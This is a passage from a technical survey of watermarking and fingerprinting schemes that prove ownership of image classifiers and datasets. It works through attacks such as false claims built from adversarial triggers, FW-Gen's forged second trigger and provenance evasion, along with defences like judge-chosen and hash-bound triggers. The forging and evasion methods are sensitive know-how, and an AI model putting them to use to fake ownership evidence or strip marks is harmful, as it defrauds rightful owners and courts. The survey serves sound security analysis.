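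Szyller and colleagues also have the judge check that the owner's model gives the triggers different labels from those the service sent out, as it should if the service changes only its outgoing answers. An accuser's model that is fooled by its own adversarial examples would fail this check. Liu and colleagues point out that the accuser can first train the model further on these altered pictures with their correct labels. The model then labels them correctly, while other people's models still make the mistakes.

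A remedy specific to DAWN is for customers to sign their inputs, so that the accuser can't alter them afterwards. To save effort, a customer could periodically sign one combined hash of many inputs. The accuser might still persuade a customer to send and sign altered pictures. The judge could punish that customer if an innocent model fails the test, but Liu and colleagues admit that this may not always be realistic.

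### Testing the triggers on other models

The accuser chooses triggers that fool models in general, so a judge can test the claim by training several models without using anything from either party and running the claimant's triggers on them. If the test identifies all of these models as stolen too, the judge rejects the claim. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues describe this check as effective for all the schemes they considered.

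The thresholds in the experiments were easy to beat because the judge had set them with honest triggers, on which unrelated models match about 10% of the labels. On the forged triggers, the judge's own models would probably score nearly as high as the victim's, so a score of 94.3% would no longer look unusual.

A judge could calculate how often this comparison leads to a false accusation. Suppose the judge trains 19 models that resemble the suspect model in data and architecture, and the claimant fixed the triggers without knowing any of the 20. If the suspect model is independent, it is no more likely than the others to have the highest score, so it scores highest at most one time in 20. This probability is much larger than 10⁻⁸⁶, but it remains valid when the claimant has searched for triggers.

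The difficult part is choosing suitable models for comparison. An innocent suspect's model may score higher than models built in other ways if it shares the accuser's architecture or public base model. The judge also needs the right kind of data. Liu and colleagues note that their attack may not work on models trained on rare or private data, because the accuser would have nothing to train on, and a judge would often lack that data too.

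An accuser could also try to learn how the judge's models behave by submitting many claims, and then make triggers that fool the victim's model but not the judge's. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them, which would hardly affect honest owners because disputes are rare.

This defence still depends on dates. If the victim's model is already available when the accuser starts, the accuser can query it and search for triggers that fool it but not other models. The judge's models would then match few of the labels, which would seem to confirm the accusation. The fourth check would not prevent this if the victim had never registered a commitment, because there would be no date to compare. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp.

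### Letting the judge choose the triggers

The judge can instead pick the triggers and give them to the owner, who trains the model to respond to them. A false accuser would receive random abstract images with random labels, and an independent ten-class model would match about 10% of them. This restores the assumption behind the binomial formula, because the claimant had no influence on the images or labels.

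The arrangement takes more effort because every owner has to contact the judge before releasing a model, although few will ever have a dispute. Where the triggers depend on the model, as in EWE, the owner has to hand over the model as well. The judge also accumulates everyone's triggers, and a leak would help thieves remove the backdoors. For fingerprints such as the conferrable examples, the owner doesn't have to train the model on them, so the judge can wait until there is a dispute. The owner then needs a dated commitment only to the model.

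Judge-chosen triggers don't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data before the judge is involved. For ordinary trigger sets, however, they are the most convincing defence available against false accusers, if owners accept a registry that takes part in every release.

### Proofs of correct generation and hardened models

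Cryptographic proofs can show that a computer ran a given program correctly without anyone rerunning it. An owner could in principle use such a proof to show that the triggers came from the prescribed procedure. But in most schemes the procedure begins with choosing some images, and the proof covers only the later steps. An accuser can therefore start with adversarial examples and follow every remaining step honestly.

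The proof is more useful for fingerprints, where a program computes the test inputs from the finished model. It would also have to cover the model's training, because an accuser could otherwise prepare a model that yields suitable inputs. Liu and colleagues think that proving the training would take far too much computation.

Potential victims can also protect themselves with adversarial training, in which they generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the model their correct labels. Liu and colleagues measured only this defence. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the false-claim score from 94.3% to 32.5% and accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

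They describe the result as effective, but 32.5% is still above the mixed threshold of 29% that they recommend for this scheme, so the false claim would fail only at the extracted threshold of 48%. An accuser could also make larger alterations than the model had learned to withstand, although a judge might then notice them. Innocent developers would have to give up accuracy and computing time in case somebody accuses them.

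### Fingerprints with a prescribed target

In *FIT-Print* (2025, revised 2026), Shao, Zhu and colleagues looked for a way to defend fingerprints against false claims. In many fingerprinting methods, the judge sends the same pictures to two models and concludes that one comes from the other if their outputs are similar enough. These methods don't involve wrong labels, so a false accuser can reverse the usual attack and alter pictures to make them unusually easy to classify. All good models then give the correct label with high confidence, so their outputs are similar.

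Shao and colleagues tried this attack on three existing methods, using a single step of the fast gradient sign method in the opposite direction. For ModelDiff, tested on dog breeds, the average distance between independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093. This was below the 0.108 average for real copies, so the independent models now looked more similar than the copies. The attack was less effective against Zest, where the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the 0.095 for copies.

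Their answer is to compare the suspect model with a pattern that the owner registers in advance, such as a logo of 16 by 16 black and white squares, or 256 bits. In the simpler of their two versions, each bit uses a picture and an altered copy of it. The judge sends both to the suspect model and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists of probabilities, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have no class in common. A similarity of at least 0.924 counts as one colour and anything lower as the other. The owner adjusts the alterations until the owner's model and some modified versions of it reproduce the logo.

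The judge accepts up to 80 wrong bits out of 256. If every bit were a coin toss, an innocent model would pass about once in a billion times. In the experiments, all 48 copied or modified models passed, including some adapted to a new task, and no independent model passed in any of the 144 comparisons. The existing black-box methods wrongly flagged independent models as copies in 4% to 40% of these comparisons. However, at least half of the 144 comparisons paired a flower classifier with a dog classifier, whereas a false accuser would choose a victim with the same task.

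Shao and colleagues also simulated an accuser who adds independent models to the search, much as Liu and colleagues had done. The error rates on other independent models hardly changed and stayed above the limit. The safety margin was smaller when a service returned only labels. Independent models then got 37% to 40% of the bits wrong on average, against a limit of about 32%.

The simulated accuser still followed the prescribed search, which penalises large alterations. An accuser who ignored that search could attack the version with picture pairs more simply, by registering photographs of two different flowers for each bit that requires a low similarity and the same photograph twice for each of the others. Any accurate flower classifier would then reproduce the logo. To prevent this, the judge would have to limit how much the two pictures in a pair may differ, because the published acceptance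 rule counts only wrong bits. Even with a limit, transferable adversarial examples might produce the low similarities. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of resistance to false claims.

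## An accused party's second trigger for a watermarked dataset

A company that trained on a marked dataset starts forging a trigger only after the owner complains, so it can't have the earlier registration date. Li, Liu and colleagues expected this to rarely matter, because few dataset owners register anything. In their study, first posted in November 2024 and later revised and retitled, the company trains a small network called FW-Gen to produce the second trigger. The company then submits both sets of test results to a court and argues that the owner's trigger is not distinctive.

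Once the case begins, the owner has to show the court the trigger, some marked images and the target label, and the accused company can see them too. The company still needs a model that never learned the owner's cross, so that it can check that the new trigger has no effect on innocent models. To train that model, it has to separate the marked images from the rest.

### Finding the marked images

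FW-Gen's makers used a detector from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021). The detector relies on the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Brightness and colour mostly change gradually across a photograph, so low-frequency waves carry most of the content. A stamped cross has sharp edges, which need high-frequency waves. Blending two unrelated pictures also adds high-frequency waves, because neighbouring pixels then vary more.

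The detector has to learn to recognize altered pictures without knowing the trigger. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 50,000 altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or faint traces of another picture. It detected 90.5% of pictures with a white square in the corner and between 96.3% and 100% of pictures with six other triggers, though it had not been trained on any of these triggers. A detector that worked directly on the pixels detected only 1.4% of the pictures with the white square.

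Li, Liu and colleagues got similar results for their six marking methods on CIFAR-10. The detector found 90.2% of the images marked with a stamped pattern and at least 99.1% of those marked with the other methods. They give no false-alarm rate, but one can be calculated from the original experiment, where half the test images were clean and the overall accuracy for the white square was 94.1%. The detector must have flagged about 2.3% of the clean images.

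At these rates, the accused company may fail to get rid of the backdoor. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 training images carry the cross. The detector finds 4,510 of them and also removes about 1,035 clean images. Of the 44,455 images left, 490 still have the cross, or 1.1%. That may be enough to plant the backdoor again, since Huang and colleagues reached a success rate of about 90% with 1% of the images marked. The supposedly clean model would then react to the cross as well. If every marked image has the same pattern, the company can avoid this by searching the remaining images for exact copies of it. That doesn't work for the chest X-rays of Kulkarni and colleagues, where each marked image has its own faint alteration. They also mark only X-rays that already have the target label, so the company can't find the marked ones by looking for wrong labels.

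The accused also needs clean pictures to train the detector, but may have none from a dataset that the owner published already marked. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 caught 99.6% of the white squares on German road signs, but its overall accuracy of 68.2% implies that it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. After further training with 100 clean signs, it flagged only about 17% of the clean signs and still caught 96% of the squares. But the same training lowered the detection rate for blended pictures from 96% to 46%.

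### A generator that starts from noise

FW-Gen is a variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder, which condenses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a picture. In the variational kind, the encoder gives a range for each number and the decoder receives a random value from that range, so the decoder also learns to make sensible pictures from new lists. People usually train such a network to reproduce its input, but FW-Gen receives an image of random noise and returns a trigger. Its training depends only on how two classifiers, the accused model and the clean model, respond to that trigger. Both classifiers stay frozen while FW-Gen learns.

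Write t_o for the owner's trigger and t_f for the forged one. For a clean picture x, let p̃(x) be the accused model's list of probabilities and p(x) the clean model's. The correct label is y, and the target label is ỹ. The first loss concerns the accused model:

L_W = Σ α·T²·CE(p̃_T(x + t_o), p̃_T(x + t_f)) + (1 − α)·CE(ỹ, p̃(x + t_f)).

CE is the cross-entropy, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The second part is small when the accused model gives the target label to pictures with the forged trigger. The first part transfers the accused model's full output on the owner's trigger, including how confident the model is and which labels it ranks second and third. Training a network to imitate another's outputs in this way is called distillation.

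The second loss does the same with the clean model:

L_B = Σ α·T²·CE(p_T(x + t_o), p_T(x + t_f)) + (1 − α)·CE(y, p(x + t_f)).

The cross hardly affects a clean model, so the first part trains the generator to produce a trigger that has similarly little effect. The second part penalises triggers that stop the clean model from giving the correct label. The generator minimises L_W + L_B.

The subscript T stands for a temperature. Before a classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities, the forger divides them by T, which makes the probabilities more equal. Li, Liu and colleagues used extremely high temperatures, 500 for the cross and 800 for the other triggers. If one of ten classes has a score 10 points above the rest, its ordinary probability is above 99.9%. At T = 500 it is 10.2%, and each of the others gets slightly less than 10%. The factor T² compensates for these tiny differences.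 At such temperatures, the first part of each loss is roughly a constant plus

(1/2c) Σ (u_k − v_k)²,

where c is the number of classes, and u_k and v_k are the model's raw scores for class k with the owner's and the forged trigger, each list shifted to average zero. The generator is therefore trying to match every raw score.

Neither loss rewards the forged trigger for looking different, and the owner's cross would do almost perfectly on both. The generator produces a different pattern because it starts from noise and many patterns give the right scores. Li, Liu and colleagues compared the two triggers using three standard measures of image similarity and LIME, a method that estimates which parts of a picture influenced a classifier's answer. LIME highlighted different regions for the two triggers.

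### What Theorem 1 assumes

Under the study's definition, a forgery succeeds if the new trigger looks different from the owner's, the marked model responds to both in the same way, and the clean model responds to neither. The result mentioned earlier, Theorem 1, is that if the responses to the two triggers follow exactly the same distribution, any test statistic computed from them also has the same distribution for both.

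This is correct, but equal distributions don't imply equal p-values in a given run. A judge who tests the two triggers on separate random samples of 100 photographs will get two different p-values, just as they would if they tested the same trigger on two separate samples.

Trained generators also don't satisfy the assumption exactly, but a weaker result holds if the responses to the two triggers are close. Suppose that no kind of response is more than δ more likely with one trigger than with the other. The chances of passing a test on m independent pictures then differ by at most mδ. With δ = 0.001 and 100 pictures, that is 10 percentage points. For a faint line on ImageNet pictures, the measured success rates were 81.0% for the owner's trigger and 86.9% for the forged one, so δ is at least 0.059. The limit for 100 pictures is then above 1, which guarantees nothing. A judge could easily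 tell these two triggers apart with the 10,000 test pictures, but that wouldn't help the owner, because the forged trigger is the stronger one.

The theorem doesn't say whether such a trigger exists. For this, Li, Liu and colleagues argue that a robust model changes its output only a little when its input changes a little:

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖.

They conclude that at least one slightly different trigger must behave exactly like the original. The inequality shows only that a tiny change, such as slightly altering the shade of one pixel in the cross, leaves the output nearly the same. A court would regard the altered cross as the same cross. For a pattern that looks quite different, the right-hand side is so large that the inequality rules out very little, so the claim that such a pattern can behave like the original rests on the experiments.

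### How the forged triggers scored

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 100,000 training images. The six marking methods were a stamped pattern, a faintly blended pattern, a trigger that changes only a few pixels, a natural image, a small square and a logo-like watermark. The stamped and blended patterns each came in two versions, a cross and a line, which makes eight triggers. For each trigger, Li, Liu and colleagues marked 10% of the training images and labeled them class 0 ("airplane" in CIFAR-10). They then trained two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on each marked dataset, for 32 combinations of dataset, trigger and network.

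The forged trigger had a success rate of at least 86.9% in all 32 cases. Its rate was never more than 1.2 percentage points below that of the owner's trigger. For faint lines, it was about 5 to 6 points higher than the owner's, except on one network, where it was 3.9 points higher. The second part of L_W probably explains these gains, since it rewards the target label even where the owner's trigger fails to produce that label.

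| Network and owner's trigger | Success rate, owner's | Success rate, forged | p-value, owner's | p-value, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, stamped cross | 100% | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷³ |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, faint line | 93.9% | 99.0% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹²¹ |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19, stamped line | 99.6% | 98.4% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹² | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, faint cross | 90.9% | 95.3% | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
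| ImageNet, ResNet-18, faint line | 81.0% | 86.9% | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| ImageNet, VGG-19, faint line | 89.3% | 94.4% | 1.2 × 10⁻³¹ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷² |

These p-values come from the paired t-test on probabilities. The forged trigger had a smaller p-value than the owner's trigger in 11 of the 16 results for crosses and lines, a larger one in four, and an equal one in the remaining result. All of these p-values are far below 0.05, so a judge would accept either party's trigger.

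The near-perfect match in the first row does not require precise imitation, because any two fully effective triggers would give nearly the same p-value. If both raise the target label's probability to almost 1 on every picture, the differences that the t-test uses depend only on the plain pictures, which are the same in both tests.

The control on the clean model is less convincing. For every cross and line, the study lists the same ΔP for the owner's trigger and the forged one, to two significant digits. On one network both are 0.00079, and on another both are 0.000054. Two patterns that look different are unlikely to agree that closely 16 times. The description of this control mentions only pictures with the owner's trigger, so most likely one measurement was listed twice. If so, how little the forged triggers affect clean models remains uncertain. The training does favor a small effect,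 but only on one particular clean model. A judge should train several other clean models and test the forged trigger on them.

### When the service returns only labels

If the tester sees only labels, the study uses the Wilcoxon test, and the forgery is less reliable. For a stamped line on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the study lists a p-value of 0 for the owner's trigger and 0.015 for the forged one. A second table gives 0.15 for what appears to be the same forged trigger, which would fail at the 0.05 level. The forged trigger's success rate was 99.9%, slightly above the owner's 99.8%, so its worse p-value reflects the test's dependence on how the classes are numbered more than any weakness of the trigger. On VGG-19, the forged line's p-value was also a little worse, at 0.0030 against the owner's 0.0015.

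Faint patterns gave the opposite result. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-19, the p-value was 0.0055 for the owner's faint line and was listed as 0 for the forged trigger. On ImageNet, the forged faint cross had a p-value of 0.0074 with ResNet-18, compared with the owner's 0.0099, and 0.0030 with VGG-19, compared with the owner's 0.0093.

On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the Wilcoxon test detected neither the owner's faint line nor the forged trigger, and both had a p-value of 1. The accused has no reason to forge a trigger here, because the owner's evidence already fails. Li, Liu and colleagues count equal results like this one as consistent with their claim that the triggers are equivalent. That is formally correct, but a test that detects neither trigger doesn't show whether a forger can defeat a working test.

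### Training with one loss at a time

The study also trained the generator with each loss alone, for the crosses and lines on all four networks. With L_B alone, the forged triggers had success rates between 0.1% and 2.0%, and every p-value was 1. This was inevitable because L_B only trains the generator to leave a clean model's predictions unchanged.

The loss L_W alone was enough in 14 of the 16 cases, with success rates of at least 95.5%. The two exceptions were both on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19, where adding L_B raised the success rate from 16.5% to 100% for the stamped cross and from 45.3% to 97.0% for the faint line. Adding L_B lowered the success rate in nine cases. The largest drop was from 95.5% to 86.9%, for the faint line on ImageNet with ResNet-18.

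Li, Liu and colleagues infer that L_B also helps a trigger work on the marked model. It is hard to see why it would, because L_B does not involve that model or the target label. They report only one result per setting, so the two low rates could also come from training runs that went badly. Repeating those runs from other random starting points would show whether they did.

In this comparison, the entry for the cross with a success rate of 16.5% doesn't fit the others. It has a ΔP of 0.17 and a p-value of 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but with the margin of 0.2 from the 2022 version of the test, a mean rise of 0.17 would give a p-value above 0.5. Either the study used a smaller margin or the entry is a mistake.

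### Why a marked model reacts to several patterns

FW-Gen had forerunners in research on removing backdoors. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network with a single 3-by-3-pixel trigger, then tried to reconstruct the trigger from the network. Each attempt produced a different pattern. The patterns formed a continuous range, and many worked better than the original trigger.

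They then trained generators to turn noise into such triggers. Once a generator's triggers reached its required level of success, the training rewarded it for variety. Unlike FW-Gen, these generators needed neither the original trigger nor a clean model, though they did need the trigger's approximate size.

To repair a network, Qiao and colleagues trained it on correctly labeled pictures stamped with generated triggers. The repair never used the original triggers, but it reduced their success rates from between 92.3% and 99.8% to between 1.2% and 5.9%. When the repair used a single reconstructed trigger, the result was much less predictable, with success rates between 2.4% and 51.4%. The generated triggers and the original evidently rely on largely the same thing in the network. If that also holds for FW-Gen's triggers, the accused company's second trigger works because the owner planted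 the first.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made substitute triggers from a backdoored model alone, without its training data or original trigger. They put a noise-removing network in front of the classifier and averaged its predictions over noisy copies of each picture. Adversarial examples for this combination contain coloured regions that a person can recognise. They cropped one of these regions, or copied its main colour, to make a patch of 30 by 30 pixels. On a classifier for five ImageNet classes, the best patch succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original trigger.

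The same procedure mostly failed on clean classifiers. In a user study, people with a basic knowledge of machine learning made patches that succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored classifiers and 6% on clean ones. The five people who used the full method were also right 89% of the time about whether a classifier had a backdoor. This is awkward for an accused company, because a second trigger that is easy to make suggests that its model has a backdoor. But the evidence covers only patches. Sun and colleagues say that their method doesn't apply directly to blended patterns, and FW-Gen's triggers may cover the whole picture.

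More recently, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tried to find substitutes that use the planted backdoor and not some unrelated weakness. They looked at the 512 numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. Averaging these over plain pictures and over triggered ones, and taking the difference, gives the direction in which the trigger moves a picture inside the network. Moving plain CIFAR-10 pictures along this direction raised the target label's average probability from about 7% to nearly 100%. Their search for a substitute then maximises

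−CE(f(x), ỹ) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩,

where φ(x) is the list of 512 numbers, d is the direction and β sets how much the direction counts. An accused company could run this search, as it knows the owner's trigger and has the parameters.

The search altered each pixel by at most 32 out of 255 and succeeded on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures for a ResNet-18 whose original trigger was a stamped square. The square itself succeeded on 97.3%. But an ordinary targeted adversarial attack, which ignores the direction, reached 99.9%, so Abad and colleagues warn that a high success rate may come from ordinary adversarial examples. They tested the original triggers on clean networks, where the success rate was about 10%, but report no such comparison for the substitutes, so it is unclear how much the backdoor contributed. Their argument that substitutes must exist has a similar weakness, because they define the "backdoor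 region" as everything that the final layer assigns to the target label, which includes genuine pictures of that class and any successful adversarial example.

These substitutes also differ from picture to picture, while FW-Gen makes one pattern for all pictures. In court, a judge can test a fixed pattern by adding it to new photographs. If the accused has to use the model's parameters to compute a new alteration for each photograph, the judge can recognise that as an adversarial attack.

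### What the second trigger proves in a dispute

Li, Liu and colleagues make two claims about the legal effect of the second trigger. The stronger claim is that it proves the accused didn't use the protected dataset, so a court would dismiss the case. The weaker claim is that ownership tests can't serve as evidence on their own. For example, an owner without a dated record might argue that the cross must come from the dataset because nothing else explains such a small p-value. The accused then presents a pattern that was never in the dataset but has an equally small p-value. The owner can no longer use the p-value to single out their own trigger, and has no date to rely on instead.

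The stronger claim doesn't follow from the second trigger. The accused model labels pictures with a cross as trucks, and training on the published images explains this, because they include thousands with crosses labelled "truck". The second trigger, a faint texture that also produces "truck", doesn't explain why a cross should. Anyone can check that the textures aren't in the published data.

The second trigger should change the odds of guilt very little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the judge at first considers guilt and innocence equally likely, and an arbitrary cross would work on an innocent model once in 1,000 cases. If the owner's test succeeds, the odds of guilt become about 1,000 to 1. When the company then presents a second trigger, those odds stay the same if it could have made one whether or not it had used the dataset. They go up if a second trigger is easier to make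 for a backdoored model, as Sun and colleagues' patches were.

The forgery weakens the owner's case if the owner might have cheated. An owner who can examine a competitor's model could run a search like FW-Gen's, find a pattern that works, stamp it on a tenth of the images and upload the result in place of the original dataset. The published data would then contain the pattern too. If the dataset is available only through a download link, the owner can change the file at any time. To rule this out, the judge needs a copy of the marked dataset that is demonstrably older than the accused model. The copy could come from an archive or from people who downloaded it early, so the owner doesn't necessarily need to have registered anything.

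A judge with enough computing power can also repeat the training. As Li and colleagues note in their speech study, a dataset owner has to plant the mark without knowing how somebody will train on the data. An honest owner's trigger should therefore work on most models trained on it. FW-Gen fits its trigger to one finished model. The judge could train several new networks on the published images and try both triggers on them:

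- If only the cross works, the forged trigger is a peculiarity of the accused model.
- If both work, training on the dataset also produces the reaction to the forged trigger, which supports the owner.

This test wouldn't expose an owner who had swapped the files, because networks trained on the new files would learn the fabricated pattern as well.

The company's best reply would be that it used different data, which happened to contain the second pattern. It would then have to produce that data. It could fabricate some by stamping the pattern on its own images, but the judge could train a network on those too and see whether it reacts to the cross. If the network did react, the company would have an innocent explanation for the owner's result. This could happen, given how widely backdoors generalised in the experiments of Qiao and colleagues. The FW-Gen experiments didn't test this, since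 they covered only models trained with the owner's mark and models trained on clean data.

Designers of new dataset marks have been slow to plan for an accused party who responds with a second trigger. In their 2026 X-ray scheme, Kulkarni and colleagues assume only two parties, a dataset owner and an unauthorised user. Their procedure ends with the hypothesis test and gives the user no chance to submit a rival trigger.

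### The proposed defences

Dated registration is the most effective of the defences Li, Liu and colleagues suggest. It would show which trigger came first, regardless of the p-values. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) adapts the scheme of Adi and colleagues and has the owner timestamp a hash of a secret key before deployment. A dataset owner could do the same with the downloadable file, and hashing it would take far less work than collecting 50,000 images.

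Using several triggers or target labels is less useful. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that FW-Gen requires the target label, so several labels could mislead the forger. But a company that has identified the marked images can run them through its own model to get all the labels, then train a generator for each. Several triggers help an owner who reveals only some of them at first, because the accused then has to explain each new one. The speech study already uses 20 tones, but to avoid a different problem. Li and colleagues found that attaching the same tone to every speaker made their voiceprints more alike, so the system mistook speakers for one another more often.

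A judge could also compare more than the probability of the target label. FW-Gen already uses L_W to train the forged trigger to reproduce the full list of probabilities, but the network's inner layers might reveal more. With access to the parameters, a judge could use Abad and colleagues' method to check whether the forged trigger moves pictures in the same direction as the owner's. However, ordinary adversarial attacks in their experiments often moved pictures in a similar direction, so a match wouldn't prove that the forged trigger uses the owner's backdoor.

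Li, Liu and colleagues also recommend marks that are harder to find, because the forger has to filter them out to train a clean model. Zeng and colleagues had already created a smooth trigger without high-frequency components, which reached a success rate of 97.25% on CIFAR-10 and lowered ordinary accuracy by only about one percentage point. Their original detector missed it, but a version retrained on smooth triggers classified 82.5% of the pictures correctly. Hiding the trigger protects the owner only until the dispute, because once the owner has shown it to the court, the accused can use it to train a generator and can get a clean model by training on other data.

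A company that expects an accusation may prefer to remove the owner's evidence beforehand. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack that transfers a model's useful knowledge to a new model while blocking the behaviour that ownership tests detect. The attack relies on this behaviour having little to do with the model's main task. If it works, the owner's trigger fails on the new model, and the company has no such evidence to rebut.

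## Triggers bound to their owner by hashes and signatures

Thieves, false accusers and accused companies can all forge triggers because they may present any input they find. A judge can remove most of this freedom by accepting only triggers or labels produced by a prescribed cryptographic calculation. An adversarial example would still fool the model, but the calculation would almost never produce it. In 2019, Li, Wenger and colleagues derived a single pattern from a signature in this way, and from 2020 other researchers applied the idea to whole trigger sets.

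### Hashes and signatures

Hash functions are one-way, meaning that a computer can hash a picture in microseconds, but nobody knows a practical way to find a picture that has a given hash. Changing a single pixel also changes the hash completely. A forger can use backpropagation to find which pixels to brighten to make "frog" more likely, but has no comparable method for bringing a hash closer to a desired value, and so has to try one picture after another.

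A digital signature requires a pair of keys. The signer signs a text with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can sign a new text in a realistic amount of time. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved the text. It doesn't show that the holder trained a network, because anyone can create a key pair and sign as many texts as they like.

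### A chain of noise images

*Secure neural network watermarking protocol against forging attack* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol in which the owner chooses only a first picture and a secret key. Each further trigger is computed by hashing the previous one with the key. The hash function, SHA-256, returns 256 bits, exactly enough for a block of 32 pixel values of 8 bits each. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 96 such blocks. The owner joins each block to the key, hashes it and puts the result in the same place in the next picture. One step turns a photograph into noise. A picture's label is the remainder when the hash of the whole picture is divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, a hash that ends in 7 as a decimal number gives class 7.

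A thief can still adjust the third picture until the stolen network labels it "frog", but the adjusted picture is no longer the hash of the second one. The judge recomputes the chain from the first picture and the key, and so never tests the adjusted picture. The thief can only try other starting pictures and keys.

For ten classes, Zhu and colleagues require at least 36 matches out of 38. By the binomial formula, a random chain passes with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³⁴, or roughly 2⁻¹¹⁰. In their experiments, a marked ResNet-18 gave the right label to all 38 of the owner's triggers, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.57%, compared with 90.88% for an unmarked network. Chains that weren't used in training matched 3.4 labels on average, close to the 3.8 expected by chance. The experiment can't confirm a probability as small as 10⁻³⁴, which comes from the calculation and depends on the assumption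 that the hash function behaves like a random one.

A thief can still follow the protocol and train a second chain into the stolen network. Zhu and colleagues argue that the owner can then show the judge a version of the network with only one mark, which the thief can't do. When they trained a second set of triggers into marked networks, at least 99% of the owner's triggers still worked.

### Three levels of ROSE

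Kallas and Furon recommend that the judge presume every claimant to be a forger until both rarity and forging work are high. Forging work is the computation an adversary needs to produce a trigger set that the judge would accept. In their scheme, ROSE, the triggers are ordinary training images with random labels. It has three levels, which differ in how the owner obtains the labels.

Suppose there are 40 triggers and ten classes, and the judge requires 33 matches, or 86 bits. As in the earlier estimate, each adversarial example takes 100 gradient steps, and each step requires two model evaluations.

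At level 0, a secret key seeds a random number generator, which produces the labels. The judge reruns it to check that nobody chose the labels by hand. A thief can pick a key, generate 40 labels and alter 40 photographs until the stolen network assigns them those labels. This takes 40 × 100 × 2 = 8,000 model evaluations.

At level 1, the label depends on a hash of the picture and the key, so altering a picture also changes its prescribed label. Starting again after each label change would take ten attempts per picture on average, or 80,000 evaluations.

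But a thief who has made a picture that the network labels "frog" can change the lowest bit of one pixel, for example from 143 to 142. The network will almost certainly still label the picture "frog", but the hash is completely different and has a 1 in 10 chance of giving the label "frog". If it doesn't, the thief changes another pixel. On average this takes ten hashes per picture, or 400 for the set, which requires very little computation. Unless the judge insists on wrong labels, the thief can even leave out the adversarial examples and flip bits until the hash gives the network's ordinary label.

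At level 2, the owner hashes all 40 pictures together and uses the result to generate all 40 labels. Changing one bit in one picture redraws every label, so a thief with 32 matches who needs one more can't keep the 32 and work on the rest. Each change is a new draw with about a 2⁻⁸⁶ chance of giving 33 or more matches, so the thief needs about 2⁸⁶ draws and has to hash 40 pictures for each.

| Source of the labels | Forging work in general | Forging work in the example |
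|---|---|---|
| Level 0: random generator | 2st evaluations | 8,000 evaluations |
| Level 1: hash of each picture | 2st evaluations + sc hashes | 8,000 evaluations + 400 hashes |
| Level 2: hash of all pictures together | 2st evaluations + s·2^R hashes | 8,000 evaluations + 40 × 2⁸⁶ hashes |

Here s is the number of triggers, t the number of gradient steps, c the number of classes and R the rarity in bits. The last entry is about 3 × 10²⁷ hashes, which would take roughly 100 million years at a trillion per second. The factor of 40 may be too high, because a forger who changes only the last picture can reuse most of the calculation for the other 39. Without that factor, the forger would still need 2⁸⁶ hashes.

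### The judge's threshold and the forger's work

The R in the formula is the rarity the judge requires, not the rarity the owner's triggers achieve. Even if an owner's set scores 86 bits, a forger needs to reach only 20 if that is all the judge requires. At level 2, reaching 20 bits takes about 40 × 2²⁰ (42 million) hashes, which an ordinary computer can do in a few minutes.

Kallas and Furon use a 20-bit threshold when they test whether a thief can remove the mark by pruning. With 128 triggers, the owner needs to match only 25% of the labels. They found that pruning a network for handwritten digits or clothing pictures until it fell below this rate reduced its accuracy to below 80%, which is too low to be useful for such easy tasks. At 80 bits, which would make forgery impractical, the owner needs to match 59 of the 128 labels, or 46%. A thief could get below this rate with less pruning,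 so the network might keep more of its accuracy.

The other robustness results hold at the stricter threshold. Kallas and Furon also retrained the networks for 30 passes, stored the parameters with less precision and compressed the input images. The lowest rarity they list after any of these attacks is 86 bits. JPEG compression did the most damage, lowering the share of matching labels on CIFAR-10 by up to 32 percentage points and ordinary accuracy by 6.4 points.

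### Joint hashing and transferable examples

Joint hashing also stops the false accusers whom Liu and colleagues studied. ROSE hashes the exact pixels of the whole set, whereas DAWN hashes a coarse description of each picture. Even if an accuser has 40 pictures that nearly every classifier mislabels in the same way, they still have to find a version of the set whose hash assigns those 40 wrong labels.

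This search takes as long as the thief's. An honest developer's model is independent of the accuser's key, so each set the accuser tries has a probability of 2^(−R) of passing, however the accuser made the pictures. After q attempts, the chance of success is at most q × 2^(−R). The argument assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one, a common idealisation in cryptography. Kallas and Furon tested the scheme's robustness experimentally but report no forging attempts, so its resistance to forgery is supported by calculation alone.

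A low threshold would also undo this protection. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues' preferred method gave a threshold of 29% for abstract images. With 100 jointly hashed triggers, 29 matches provide only 23 bits of protection, so an accuser would need about ten million attempts.

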